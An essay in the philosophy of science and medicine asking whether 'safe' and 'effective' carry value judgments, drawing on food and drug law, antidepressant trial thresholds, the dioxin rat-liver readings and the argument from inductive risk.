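Stevens considered a workplace safe if the risk in it fell below some level of significance, whatever the benefits of using benzene. This is closer to the speed limit than to Lowrance's weighing. However, Stevens did not set the level, and he acknowledged that OSHA would decide which risks are significant largely on policy grounds. The evidence had to establish only how large the risk was.

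Under food law, whether an additive is safe does not depend on benefits such as better taste or lower cost. The FDA's rule is that an additive is safe if competent scientists are reasonably certain that it is not harmful under the intended conditions of use. The Delaney clause, which Congress added to the law in 1958, is stricter. It forbids the FDA to consider any additive safe if it causes cancer in people or animals that eat it, however small the dose people actually consume.

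Courts have enforced such language literally. In the 1980s the FDA wanted to permit two dyes for cosmetics, although both had caused cancer in animals. It estimated that the lifetime risk to users was at most one in nine million for one dye and one in 19 billion for the other. It considered these risks too small to matter and called the dyes safe. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA could not permit the dyes, because a Delaney clause in the law on colourings made no exception for tiny risks.

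A drug that often causes serious injuries may therefore be safe in American law, while a dye with a one-in-19-billion risk is not. Lowrance's definition fits the law on drugs, but the dyes are a counterexample if it is meant to describe every official use of the word, because the FDA had judged their risks acceptable and they still did not count as safe. A defender of Lowrance could reply that Congress had already decided which risks were acceptable when it ruled out any risk of cancer from a food additive or colouring. That is a reasonable explanation of why the clause exists, but it means that the official who applies the clause only has to find out whether the substance causes cancer, which is the division of labour that proponents of the factual view recommend.

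### Safety without the benefits

Ordinary speech also separates safety from acceptability. Most people would find it acceptable for a firefighter to enter a burning house to reach a child, but none would call it safe. Conversely, if a neighbour fires a rifle over your house for fun, at an angle that gives him a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting anyone, you may reasonably think the risk unacceptable even if you admit that you are safe. These examples are a serious problem for Lowrance's definition because they suggest that an activity's benefits help determine whether its risk is worth taking but do not make it safer.

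The philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson argued in *Safety Is More than the Antonym of Risk* (2006) that how safe something is depends on how severe and how probable the possible harms are, and on how uncertain people are about both. Their account does not mention benefits. The title refers to the common assumption that safety is the opposite of risk, so that halving one doubles the other. They thought this assumption leaves out uncertainty if risk means probability multiplied by severity.

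Two drugs with the same measured rate of harm illustrate the case for including uncertainty. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 people who have taken an old drug had a dangerous reaction, as did one of the 1,000 people who have taken a new drug. The best estimate for each is one reaction per thousand users. But by the usual statistical methods, the true rate for the old drug is probably between 0.8 and 1.2 per thousand, while the rate for the new drug could be from almost zero to more than five. Many people would call the old drug safer, even though the estimated probability and severity of harm are the same for both.

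In *Analysing Safety*, Möller (2005) had already drawn the broader conclusion that such uncertainty makes a strictly objective concept of safety unattainable. Every evaluation of a risk is an estimate, so a judgment of safety always depends partly on how much people know. He proposed an "intersubjective" concept as the closest substitute. Dependence on knowledge doesn't by itself introduce moral values. An estimate of a star's distance also depends on what astronomers know, but that doesn't make it a value judgment.

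Uncertainty about a drug's risk can be treated as a matter of probability when there is some basis for judging how likely each possible rate of harm is. Statisticians could then weight every plausible rate for the new drug and calculate an overall chance of harm, which might well be higher than one in a thousand. The old drug would be safer simply because its overall risk was lower. But sometimes there is no basis for the weights. Hansson (2006) points out in *Safe Design* that engineers also try to protect people against eventualities to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. A judgment of safety can take that kind of uncertainty into account only by considering it separately from probability.

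Leaving out benefits removes one value judgment from "safe", but others remain. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a harm and how bad each harm is. Suppose one painkiller causes ten serious bleeds per thousand users and another causes two hundred itchy rashes. To say which is safer, a doctor has to judge how much worse a bleed is than a rash, which the rates don't measure. Deciding how much a poorly understood danger should count against a well understood one also takes judgment. Möller examined the normative side of safety at greater length in *Thick Concepts in Practice* (2009).

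Sometimes, though, people who disagree about how bad a bleed is will still agree on which painkiller is safer. If one causes fewer bleeds and fewer rashes than another, its other side effects are no worse, and researchers have studied both equally well, it is safer by any sensible weighting of the harms. The factual view is therefore more plausible for "safer" than for "safe", at least in such cases. Calling the better painkiller simply "safe" also requires a judgment that its remaining harms are few enough.

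### Whether "safe" works like "flat"

Someone might object that Lowrance was wrong to reject the idea that "safe" means "free of risk". The philosopher Peter Unger argued in the 1970s that "flat" is an absolute term, meaning that a surface is flat only if it has no bumps at all. A microscope would reveal bumps on any real table, so when people call a table flat, what they say is strictly false but close enough to the truth to be useful. On a similar account, "safe" means "without any risk", and people use it loosely for things whose risk is close to zero. Some writers on aviation have defined safety as the absence of accidents.

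If this is right, the meaning of "safe" contains no value judgment. Whether a thing carries any risk is a question of fact, even if the answer is always yes. The account also explains why a manufacturer sounds evasive when it says its product is "safe, but may occasionally kill you". And it helps explain the Delaney clause, which can look like an attempt to hold officials to the strict meaning, at least for cancer.

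Comparisons such as "trains are safer than cars" are compatible with "safe" meaning either "free of risk" or "of acceptable risk". Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, found that "safe" often appears in such comparisons in everyday language, and took this to count against reading it as an all-or-nothing term. But people compare flatness too. Unger could say that a "flatter" road is one that comes closer to being flat, and by the same reasoning a "safer" train comes closer to being free of risk.

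A better reply is that even if "safe" is absolute, people use it loosely, and doing so takes a value judgment. Someone who calls a table flat is ignoring some bumps, and which bumps she may ignore depends on what the table is for. A scratch that nobody would notice on a kitchen table could ruin a billiard table. Similarly, someone who calls a drug safe is ignoring some risks, and must have judged them too unimportant to mention. The value judgment is then in the decision to use the word rather than in its meaning, but a patient who relies on the verdict relies on that judgment just as much.

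The comparison with flatness does not support the factual view, because no test can show that a risk is too small to matter for safety. A billiard table's purpose settles which bumps matter, so a manufacturer can judge its flatness without any moral view by testing whether a scratch makes the balls swerve. Hempel thought science could establish instrumental judgments of this kind. But the purpose of a safety verdict is to protect people from harm, and every risk, however small, makes some difference to that.

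Regulators sometimes try to avoid the problem by calling certain risks *de minimis*, a legal phrase for matters too trivial to deserve attention. A common figure is a lifetime risk of one in a million. This is very little for one person, but in a country of 300 million it amounts to about 300 deaths if everyone is exposed. A thousand separate exposures of that size would together give each person a risk of about one in a thousand. Fischhoff challenged the *de minimis* idea on other grounds, arguing that nobody should consider a risk apart from the benefits of the technology that causes it. Three hundred deaths may be acceptable for the sake of clean drinking water, but the same number is much harder to justify for a brighter lipstick.

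## How judgments of worth enter "effective"

"Effective" looks more factual than "safe", since a trial can test whether a sleeping pill is, in Hempel's instrumental sense, a good means to sleep. But a doctor who calls the pill effective usually implies three things:

1. The pill causes a change.
2. The change is worth having.
3. The change is large enough to matter.

Some of these claims can be true of a drug while others are false. A pill that turned every user's urine blue would cause a change, but nobody would want it. A pill that brought sleep ten seconds sooner would cause a change that people with insomnia want, but the change would be too small.

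Researchers usually test a drug's effect by checking whether the result is statistically significant. By convention, a result is significant if, were the drug useless, chance would produce a difference at least as large less than 5% of the time. Suppose the time people take to fall asleep has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 30 minutes. One trial gives a sleeping pill to 100 people and a placebo to another 100, and those on the pill fall asleep nine minutes sooner on average. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. A second trial, of a different pill, has 10,000 people in each group and finds a gap of one minute. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 2% of the time, so both results are significant.

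Both results are statistically significant, and the evidence that the pill has an effect is slightly stronger in the second trial, but few people would take a pill every night to gain one minute. *Improvements in health-related quality of life are maintained long-term*, a study of Australians taking medicinal cannabis, warns that because its sample was large, some of its statistically significant changes may not matter to patients. A significance test bears on whether a drug causes a change, and a trial also estimates how large the change is, but somebody still has to decide how large it must be to be worth having.

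### Effectiveness and disease

In *Effectiveness of Medical Interventions* (2015), the philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues that a treatment is effective only if it improves a person's health by acting on a disease. He thinks a disease must both have a basis in the body and harm the person who has it. In type 1 diabetes, the basis is a damaged pancreas that can't produce insulin, and the harms include weight loss, seizures and eventually death. An effective treatment can act on the basis, as antibiotics do when they kill bacteria, or on the harms, as painkillers do.

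If Stegenga is right, a value judgment enters "effective" through the word "disease", because biology alone can't establish that a condition is bad for someone. One of his examples is drapetomania, an illness that a physician in the American South invented in 1851 to explain why enslaved people tried to escape. A drug that stopped them from escaping would not have been an effective treatment, even though it would have done what the physician wanted, because the wish to escape from slavery is not a disease.

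Some scholars believe that most ordinary cases of depression are normal responses to life's difficulties. If they are right, these cases are not diseases, and Stegenga accepts that on his account no drug could be an effective treatment for them, even one that reliably improved people's mood. It seems more natural to say that the drug would be effective against sadness, and to ask separately whether doctors should treat sadness. People also call contraceptives effective, although pregnancy is not a disease. Stegenga deliberately leaves contraception and vaccination out of his analysis, so he explains at most what "effective" means when doctors treat the sick. American drug law is closer to Hempel's view, since its test is whether a drug has the effect that the company claims for it.

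Someone could also accept that effective treatments act on diseases but deny that "disease" is evaluative. Christopher Boorse, the best-known defender of this position, defined disease in purely biological terms in 1977. In his definition, as Stegenga quotes it, a part of the body functions normally if it contributes to survival and reproduction in the way that is statistically typical for the organism's species, sex and age group. A disease is an internal state that reduces some functional ability below typical efficiency. An effective treatment would then restore the function, and a physiologist could test for that without deciding whether anybody was better off.

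Boorse did not think that calling something a disease made it bad. Stegenga notes that homosexuality counts as a disease in Boorse's theory because it interferes with reproduction, but that Boorse denied that this made it undesirable or a reason for treatment. Many readers will count this against the theory. Boorse's defenders can answer that the classification seems offensive only to people who hear a value judgment in the word "disease", and that Boorse wanted to remove that judgment.

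Stegenga objects that biology doesn't determine whom a person should be compared with. A depressed person's brain may work unusually compared with the whole population, but typically compared with people who have suffered similar losses. He also imagines getting a head injury in a drunken bar fight. His head might be normal compared with those of other people who get into such fights, but it would still be injured. Boorse's rule excludes that comparison because it considers only age and sex. But Boorse would need a reason to prefer his groups to narrower ones, and Stegenga doubts that the reason could be purely biological.

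Even if Boorse can answer this, his definition helps with only part of the problem. Few drugs restore a function completely, and the definition doesn't specify how much recovery makes a drug effective. Side effects are a further difficulty. Stegenga points out that a nuclear bomb would eliminate a patient's cancer, and he avoids calling it effective by requiring that a treatment improve the patient's overall health. For less extreme treatments, deciding whether overall health has improved may mean weighing one harm against another, as with the strokes and bleeds.

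### The smallest difference that matters

Medical researchers have tried to measure how much improvement is enough. The minimal important difference is the smallest change on a scale that is thought to matter to patients. Researchers estimate it in two main ways.

One way to set the minimal important difference is to tie scores to an "anchor", a simpler judgment of how the patient is doing. In depression research, clinicians often score symptoms such as low mood and poor sleep on the Hamilton scale, which runs from 0 to 52 in its common 17-item version, or on the Montgomery-Åsberg scale, which runs from 0 to 60. Researchers score patients before and after treatment, and also ask whether each patient is about the same, a little better or much better. If those who are "a little better" have typically improved by five points, researchers set the minimal important difference at five points.

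The threshold for an important improvement depends on whom researchers ask. *Efficacy of new-generation antidepressants assessed with the Montgomery-Asberg Depression Rating Scale* gives thresholds of 7 points on the Hamilton scale and 8 on the Montgomery-Åsberg scale when clinicians judge the improvement, but about 4 and 5 when patients do. The threshold can also depend on how researchers ask. *Supporting the Primary Outcomes of the Mirai Trial*, which concerns a digital treatment for depression, found a threshold of about 8 points on the Montgomery-Åsberg scale with a rating of overall severity as the anchor, and about 11 with a symptom questionnaire. Researchers also have to assume that an answer of "a little better" marks an important change, though a patient might feel a little better without thinking the improvement worth taking a pill every day.

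In the other method, researchers set the threshold at some fraction of the standard deviation, or spread, of patients' scores, without asking anyone how large a change matters. In *Optimal dose and type of exercise to improve depressive symptoms*, a review of trials in older adults, the threshold on a 15-point scale was 1.3 points at 0.4 standard deviations and 1.6 points at 0.5. *Evaluating the clinical effects of GLP-1 receptor agonists for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's* used 0.3 standard deviations as its main threshold and 0.5 as a stricter check, because earlier reviews had found that researchers reported and accepted these two figures most often.

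Convention is a weak reason for choosing a particular fraction of the standard deviation as the threshold. A deeper problem is that the calculation, though objective, measures how much patients differ from one another rather than how much they care about getting better. If the fraction is one half, a trial of similar patients whose scores have a standard deviation of 4 has a threshold of 2 points. In a more varied group with a standard deviation of 8, the threshold rises to 4 points, although a 2-point improvement may matter just as much to each patient.

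### The dispute over antidepressants

The long argument over antidepressants shows how much can depend on these thresholds. In *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, Kirsch, Deacon and colleagues (2008) used data that companies had submitted to the FDA, to avoid the bias that arises when companies publish only their successful trials. They had complete results for four drugs, from 35 trials with 5,133 patients. Patients on the drugs improved by 9.60 points on the Hamilton scale, and those on placebo by 7.80.

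The drugs' average advantage was therefore 1.80 points, or 0.32 standard deviations, which was statistically significant. But the National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE), which writes treatment guidelines in the United Kingdom, had required an advantage of 3 points or 0.50 standard deviations for "clinical significance". The drugs met that threshold only for patients whose initial scores were above 28, at the upper end of very severe depression. Fountoulakis, Veroniki and colleagues (2013) disputed even this exception after reanalysing the same data by several methods in *No role for initial severity on the efficacy of antidepressants*.

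*Efficacy of antidepressants in adults*, which was sceptical of the drugs, criticised NICE for not justifying its 3-point threshold, but also described a difference of less than 2 points as unlikely to be meaningful. NICE later replaced the phrase "clinical significance" with "clinical importance". According to *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*, NICE did not specify its criteria for importance but still judged an advantage of 0.34 standard deviations unlikely to be important.

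Ten years after Kirsch's paper, Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment*, analysed 522 trials with 116,477 patients and concluded that all 21 drugs were more efficacious than placebo. Their estimate of the average advantage was 0.30 standard deviations, slightly smaller than Kirsch's, and they described the effects as "mostly modest". The two papers agree that the drugs cause an improvement and nearly agree on its size, but Kirsch's also compares that size with a threshold for importance, which plays no part in Cipriani's main conclusion.

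Cipriani's paper also used a measure that can make the benefit look larger, counting patients as responders if their scores fell by at least half. The odds of responding were 1.37 to 2.13 times as high on the drugs as on placebo. If 35 in 100 patients respond to placebo, about 42 respond to the weakest drug and 53 to the strongest. Eighteen extra responders per hundred sounds much better than two points on a 52-point scale. But a small average difference can move many people across the threshold, because a patient who starts at 24 counts as a responder if her score falls to 12 but not if it falls to 13.

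The table compares the average advantage with several thresholds.

| Threshold | Average advantage over placebo | Large enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference that is statistically significant | 1.80 Hamilton points (Kirsch and colleagues) | Yes |
| 0.30 standard deviations, as in the review of Alzheimer's and Parkinson's drugs | 0.32 (Kirsch and colleagues) | Yes, barely |
| 0.50 standard deviations (NICE) | 0.32 (Kirsch and colleagues) | No |
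| 3 Hamilton points (NICE) | 1.80 (Kirsch and colleagues) | No |
| About 4 Hamilton points, from patients' ratings | 2.07 (the Montgomery-Åsberg analysis) | No |
| 7 Hamilton points, from clinicians' ratings | 2.07 (the Montgomery-Åsberg analysis) | No |

Researchers still don't agree on a threshold, according to *Duloxetine versus 'active' placebo, placebo or no intervention for major depressive disorder*, which lists proposals from 3 to 5 Hamilton points and up to 0.875 standard deviations. The drugs' average advantage over placebo falls below most of these thresholds. But researchers often derive thresholds from changes in individual patients, while the advantage over placebo is a difference between averages. An average advantage of 2 points could mean that everyone gains 2 points, or that one patient in five gains 10 points and the rest gain nothing. In the second case, some patients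 benefit a great deal from a drug whose average advantage is below the threshold.

Defenders of the drugs also object to how critics use thresholds. Wadoo, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are antidepressants held to a different standard?* that even modest benefits can be meaningful in a chronic or recurrent illness, and that many accepted treatments elsewhere in medicine have effects of similar size. It is reasonable to ask for consistency, but that doesn't show the benefit is large enough, because doctors may be judging some of those other treatments too generously.

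One recent disagreement about fluoxetine (Prozac) for depressed children was mostly factual. Three analyses all found a statistically significant advantage over placebo, but two put it at 0.51 standard deviations and the third at only about 0.20. In *A Re-Appraisal of Three Network Meta-Analyses to Explain the Discrepancy in Findings*, Lyus, Naudet and colleagues (2026) traced the difference to a trial of 40 patients that had reported an implausibly large effect. Without that trial, the three analyses closely agreed. The third analysis had also decided in advance to treat any difference of up to 5 points on a children's depression scale as equivalent to placebo, and it found a difference of 2.8 points. The reanalysis helped settle the size of the effect, but it could not show whether 5 points was the right limit, which Lyus and colleagues acknowledge is debatable.

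### Relative and absolute measures

The same result can also sound impressive or trivial depending on how researchers express it. Suppose one drug reduces the five-year risk of a heart attack from 20% to 10%, and another, for healthier people, reduces it from 2% to 1%. Each drug halves the risk, a relative reduction of 50%, but the absolute reduction is 10 percentage points for the first drug and 1 for the second.

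Dividing 1 by the absolute reduction gives the number needed to treat, which is the number of people who must take the drug for one to benefit. It is 1/0.10 = 10 for the first drug and 1/0.01 = 100 for the second. If each drug also causes a serious side effect in 2 people out of 100, the second seriously harms two people for each one it helps.

In *Measuring Effectiveness* (2015), Stegenga argues that the choice of measure is one of several problems that lead researchers to overestimate how effective treatments are. He wants researchers to prioritize absolute measures. Hoefer and Krauss, in *Measures of effectiveness in medical research*, reply that researchers should report both absolute and relative measures. This seems right, because the two are useful for different purposes. A patient deciding whether to take a drug needs to know the absolute reduction in risk. But if a drug halves the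 risk in most groups of people, the relative reduction lets a doctor estimate the benefit for a patient whose risk is 40%, even if nobody like her took part in the trial.

The choice between reporting a relative or an absolute reduction in risk is a weaker reason to find value judgments in "effective" than the choice of a threshold. Both figures are factual, and anyone who knows the original risk can calculate one from the other. But a company could mislead people by advertising that its drug "halves the risk" without adding that the risk was only 2%.

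### Choosing the outcome

Hutchinson and Read (2014) argue in *Reframing health care* that "success" is an evaluative term and determines which data are relevant. They are objecting to the suggestion that surgeons should stick to the facts by telling patients only an operation's success rate and possible side effects. An operation that removes a man's cancerous prostate but leaves him impotent and incontinent is a success if success means survival without cancer, but it may not be if success means returning to the life he wanted.

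People agreed about much of the evidence on flibanserin, a daily pill for women distressed by low sexual desire, but disagreed about the drug's worth. The FDA twice refused to approve it before approving it in 2015. In the main trials, women on the drug averaged between a half and one more satisfying sexual event a month than women on placebo. The drug could also cause sleepiness, low blood pressure and fainting, especially with alcohol. Critics thought the benefit too small to justify these risks. Supporters answered that the condition caused real distress and that women had no other approved drug for it.

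The choice of outcome measure also affected the evidence. The company found no clear advantage over placebo in two early trials that measured desire with a daily diary, but an advantage appeared in a later trial that used a questionnaire about the previous four weeks. Neither instrument is obviously the correct measure of desire, and counting sexual events may not capture it at all.

Researchers sometimes measure a surrogate outcome, a substitute for the outcome they care about. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die if their hearts often produce extra beats. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress these beats, expecting to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that expectation in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. Debra Echt and her colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of the 755 patients who took encainide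 or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The drugs were effective at suppressing extra beats but more than doubled the death rate.

CAST is better evidence of a factual mistake than of a hidden value judgment, though critics of the factual view sometimes cite such cases. Everyone involved wanted patients to live, but doctors wrongly believed that suppressing extra beats would help. The trial does show that "effective" can mislead when a speaker leaves out the outcome. The drug was effective at suppressing extra beats, but a patient who heard only "effective" would have assumed that it was good for him.

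### Agreeing on the outcome in advance

Defenders of the factual view have a good reply to all these examples. They can extend the argument about stated standards to trials. Before a trial begins, researchers can decide with patients which outcome matters and how much improvement would be worthwhile.

*The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial* recommends that researchers compare their results with a "smallest worthwhile effect" they chose in advance. Unlike a minimal important difference, this threshold depends on the treatment as well as the scale, because people may want more benefit from months of exhausting exercise than from a tablet. The preferred way to find it is to survey people about the trade-off. *Public acceptance and expectations for Lecanemab*, a survey about an Alzheimer's drug, illustrates the method. Researchers describe the disease and the treatment's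 drawbacks, explain how many people would get worse without it, and ask how effective the treatment would have to be for the respondent to accept it. If such a survey isn't feasible, a panel of researchers, clinicians and patients can agree on a figure.

Suppose a panel decides that a sleeping pill must bring sleep 15 minutes sooner to be worth its cost and the grogginess it causes. If the trial finds an improvement of nine minutes, the pill has fallen short, and its manufacturer and its critics must both accept this. Choosing the outcome measure in advance also prevents the manufacturer from searching afterwards for one on which the pill looks better. The reply therefore holds for the trial's result.

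It is less successful for the word "effective" on its own, because patients want different things. Apel, Scheel-Barteit and colleagues (2026), in *Public thresholds for antidepressant effectiveness and adverse drug reaction rates*, asked 208 people in Germany to imagine being moderately depressed, with a score of 34 on the Montgomery-Åsberg scale. On average, respondents wanted an improvement of about 18 points before they would accept a side effect. That figure can't be compared directly with antidepressants' advantage of about 3 points over placebo, because it includes any improvement that would have happened on placebo. The sample was small and not representative.

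The variation in the answers is more informative than the average. Among people who would accept a reduced sex drive at all, the improvement they required had a standard deviation of about 9 points. For seizures, 127 people said no improvement would be enough, while others named a figure. If patients' real preferences vary this much, any single threshold will be too low for some and too high for others. A patient who would be happy to fall asleep five minutes sooner can accept that the sleeping pill failed the panel's test and still reasonably say that a pill is effective if it helps her fall asleep nine minutes sooner.

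## How much evidence a verdict needs: the argument from inductive risk

Suppose everyone agrees that a sleeping pill is worth taking if it helps people fall asleep nine minutes sooner. A regulator still has to decide whether the evidence for that benefit is good enough, because a trial's result can be wrong because of chance or a flaw in its design. According to the argument from inductive risk, this decision requires a value judgment even when everyone agrees on what "effective" means.

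### Rudner's argument

The best-known version comes from the American philosopher Richard Rudner. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), where "qua" means "in the role of", he set aside some weaker arguments for the same conclusion. People need values to decide that science is worth doing or to choose one problem over another, and their wishes sometimes bias their results. Defenders of the value-free ideal had a ready answer, which was that the first two decisions come before the science starts and that bias is a fault good scientists try to remove. Rudner wanted to show that even a perfect scientist has to make value judgments. He argued as follows:

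1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it must be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists, as scientists, therefore make value judgments.

Rudner compared two factory products. People want to be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but they settle for much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had thought that was sure enough.

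The argument from inductive risk does not permit wishful thinking. Elliott (2011) points out that Rudner and C. West Churchman, who made a similar argument in 1948, both thought it wrong to accept a hypothesis merely because it suits one's values. For example, a manufacturer's hope that its pill works is not evidence that it does, no matter how much good the pill would do.

Step 4 is convincing if accepting a hypothesis means acting on it, but doubtful if accepting the hypothesis only means believing it. Hansson's man with the revolver can believe that it is empty while refusing to let anyone fire it at his head. A chemist might believe that a drug contains no poison without recommending that anyone swallow it. This is a serious problem for Rudner's conclusion about science in general, but it matters less for verdicts, because people take a drug when a regulator declares it safe.

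### Douglas on methods

Rudner wrote about accepting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended his argument to the earlier decisions scientists make when they choose a method, describe their data and interpret them. An error at any of these stages may harm other people. But Douglas allowed that scientists gain little by considering the consequences of an error that is extremely unlikely or would affect nobody outside their field, as in some research on beams of atoms.

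Her example of a choice of method was the level of statistical significance. A false positive indicates an effect where there is none, and a false negative misses a real effect. The table gives the chance of each error under three tests of different strictness, using the earlier trial that gave a sleeping pill to 100 people and a placebo to another 100.

| Chance that a useless pill passes | Average gain the trial must find | Chance that a pill with a true gain of nine minutes fails |
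|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4 minutes | 20% |
| 2.5% | 8.3 minutes | 44% |
| 0.5% | 10.9 minutes | 68% |

A stricter test passes fewer useless pills but fails more good ones. Researchers can reduce both errors at once only by improving the trial. With 400 people in each group, a test that passes 2.5% of useless pills would fail the good one only about 1% of the time. Larger studies are expensive, though. Douglas put the cost of a two-year cancer study on just 200 rats at roughly $3 million.

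In studies of toxic chemicals, a false positive makes a harmless substance look dangerous, so regulators may impose needless costs on industry. A false negative makes a dangerous substance look harmless, so the public may remain exposed to it. Douglas argued that anyone who deliberately chooses a significance level has to decide how to balance these consequences. She accepted that most researchers instead follow the custom of their field or the settings of their software.

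Researchers also have to choose between slow tests and quick ones. Todt, Rodríguez Alcázar and Luján (2010) report in *Practical Values and Uncertainty in Regulatory Decision-making* that an animal study of one substance typically takes five to seven years and costs about $2 million, while short-term tests are much faster and cheaper but slightly less reliable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 untested chemicals are toxic and a regulator has $200 million to test them. It can afford animal studies of 100 chemicals, which would identify about ten of the toxic ones. A quick test at a tenth of the price would cover all 1,000. Even if it missed 20 toxic chemicals and wrongly flagged 90 harmless ones, it would identify 80 toxic ones. A regulator that wanted to protect people would therefore probably choose the quick test, even though animal studies would be the better choice if its only aim were to be right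 about each chemical it examined.

### The rat livers

Douglas's main case concerns dioxin, an industrial pollutant. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study in which they gave rats dioxin. The daily doses were 1, 10 and 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, and a control group received none. Regulators relied heavily on the results for female rats, some of which developed liver tumours.

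Pathologists have examined the slides of those livers at least three times. After the original reading in 1978, Robert Squire read them again in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). For the 1990 reading, the paper industry hired a company called PATHCO to assemble a team of seven pathologists. Nobody had repeated the experiment, but the number of rats judged to have tumours changed with each reading. The 1990 team counted tumours in two control rats, one rat on the lowest dose and nine of the 50 on the middle dose. The new count made dioxin look less dangerous, and Maine relaxed its regulation of dioxin as a result.

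The seven pathologists used a classification that experts had introduced in the 1980s to make such readings clearer. They still disagreed about many abnormalities, so they voted. Their report described agreement among four of the seven as a "consensus".

Douglas inferred that reading a slide takes judgment, and that a pathologist has to decide how to classify borderline cases. Counting them all as harmless will raise few false alarms but may leave the public exposed to a carcinogen, while counting them all as tumours will protect the public better but may lead to unnecessary rules for industry.

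Douglas supported hiding from the pathologists which dose each rat received, but explained why this could not fully solve the problem here. If blinded pathologists make the same mistakes about dosed and undosed rats, the difference between the groups should stay roughly the same. However, the two higher doses had visibly poisoned the livers, so an experienced pathologist could recognise slides from those groups, which included most of the borderline slides. The pathologists could therefore foresee whether their errors would make regulation stricter or looser.

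The case is good evidence that experts can disagree about raw data as well as conclusions. It is weaker evidence that values caused the disagreement, since seven honest people with the same values might classify a blurry abnormality differently. But Douglas's claim was mainly about what scientists ought to do. If a pathologist can foresee that one kind of error will harm people more than another, she shouldn't ignore that difference.

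Some toxicologists believed that dioxin had a threshold dose below which it caused no cancer. Among the same livers, eight of the nine with tumours in the middle-dose group showed signs of poisoning, as did every liver with a tumour at the highest dose, but none did at the lowest dose or in the controls. Perhaps the poisoning killed liver cells, and the tumours arose as the liver rapidly replaced them. In that case, a dose too small to poison the liver would not cause these tumours.

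Others thought the study was too small to show whether there was a threshold. If the lowest dose gave one rat in a hundred a tumour, there would be a 61% chance that none of 50 rats got one from the dioxin. The same rate among a million people would mean 10,000 tumours. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States. Douglas held that scientists choosing between two plausible interpretations with such different consequences should consider which mistake would be worse.

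### A rule for deciding

Decision theory makes Rudner's fourth step precise. Let *p* be the probability that a product does net good, *A* the loss from wrongly approving it, and *R* the loss from wrongly rejecting it. A regulator who approves the product will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss from approval is (1 − *p*)*A*. The expected loss from rejection is *pR*. Approval is the better choice when

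(1 − *p*)*A* < *pR*.

Adding *pA* to both sides gives *A* < *p*(*A* + *R*), so the regulator should approve when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

Suppose two officials read the same trials and agree that a drug is 60% likely to do net good. The first considers wrongful approval four times as bad as wrongful rejection, so she needs a probability above 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 and refuses the drug. The second considers wrongful approval only a quarter as bad as wrongful rejection, so he needs a probability above 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and approves it.

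Differences in how officials weigh the two errors matter less when the evidence is stronger. If a favorable verdict had a 0.99 probability of being correct, an official would refuse the drug only if they thought wrongful approval was more than 99 times as bad as wrongful refusal. This supports Douglas's point that values matter little when an error is very unlikely.

The rule is simpler than real regulation. A regulator can ask for another trial instead of approving or rejecting a drug, or approve it and withdraw it later. Estimating *p* also requires deciding what counts as net good. An official who thinks a bleed is worse than a stroke will assign a different probability from one who doesn't.

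### Errors about drugs

The argument applies to drug regulation too. *Drug Regulation and the Inductive Risk Calculus* (Stegenga 2017) describes the two errors in much the same way. Rejecting a good drug deprives patients of it and needlessly costs the company money, while approving a bad one harms people, wastes resources and displaces better treatments. Stegenga calls weighing these errors an "inductive risk calculus" and concludes that American regulators do it badly.

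Stegenga believes that researchers tend to overestimate how well treatments work, so he has particular reason to worry about wrongful approval. The FDA usually asks for at least two successful trials, but how strict this requirement is depends on how many trials the company runs. If a company runs only two trials of a useless drug, and each has a 2.5% chance of a false positive, the chance that both succeed is 1 in 1,600. If it runs ten, the chance that at least two succeed is about 1 in 40. Two successes are therefore much weaker evidence when there were also eight failures, and the FDA has to decide how much those failures count.

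In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, the American economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) make nearly the opposite complaint, that the FDA cares too much about deaths a drug causes and too little about deaths it could have prevented. They imagine a drug that raises a patient's chance of survival by *i* through its benefits and lowers it by *r* through its side effects. If a death caused by the drug counts *w* times as much as a death prevented, the drug is worth taking only when *i* is greater than *wr*. With *w* at 1.5, a drug that saves 15% of patients and kills 10% is exactly at the threshold. Viscusi and Zeckhauser would set *w* at 1 and approve it, because patients would then be more likely to survive.

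Of every 25 patients whose fate the drug changes, it saves 15, or 60%. This is also the decision rule's threshold when one error is 1.5 times as bad as the other, since 1.5/(1.5 + 1) = 0.6.

Zeckhauser had faced the choice in his own family. Doctors told his wife, who had advanced breast cancer, that a bone marrow transplant would carry a 4% chance of killing her and that they didn't like to perform such procedures. When pressed, they guessed that it would raise her chance of survival by 10 percentage points. She had the transplant and recovered. We can't tell from her recovery whether the decision was right, but the couple reasoned well if the doctors' estimates were sound.

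Viscusi and Zeckhauser also object to the FDA's dislike of uncertainty. They compare a treatment that is known to work half the time with a new one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Each has a 50% chance of working the first time. But if the new treatment works, the chance that it will work again rises to about 67%, and if it fails, the patient can switch to the old one. Over two rounds, a patient who starts with the new treatment can expect about 1.08 successes, against 1 for the old. The new treatment is still better if any failure is fatal. A patient then has a one in three chance of surviving two rounds of it, against one in four for the old treatment, because surviving the first round is evidence that the new treatment works well.

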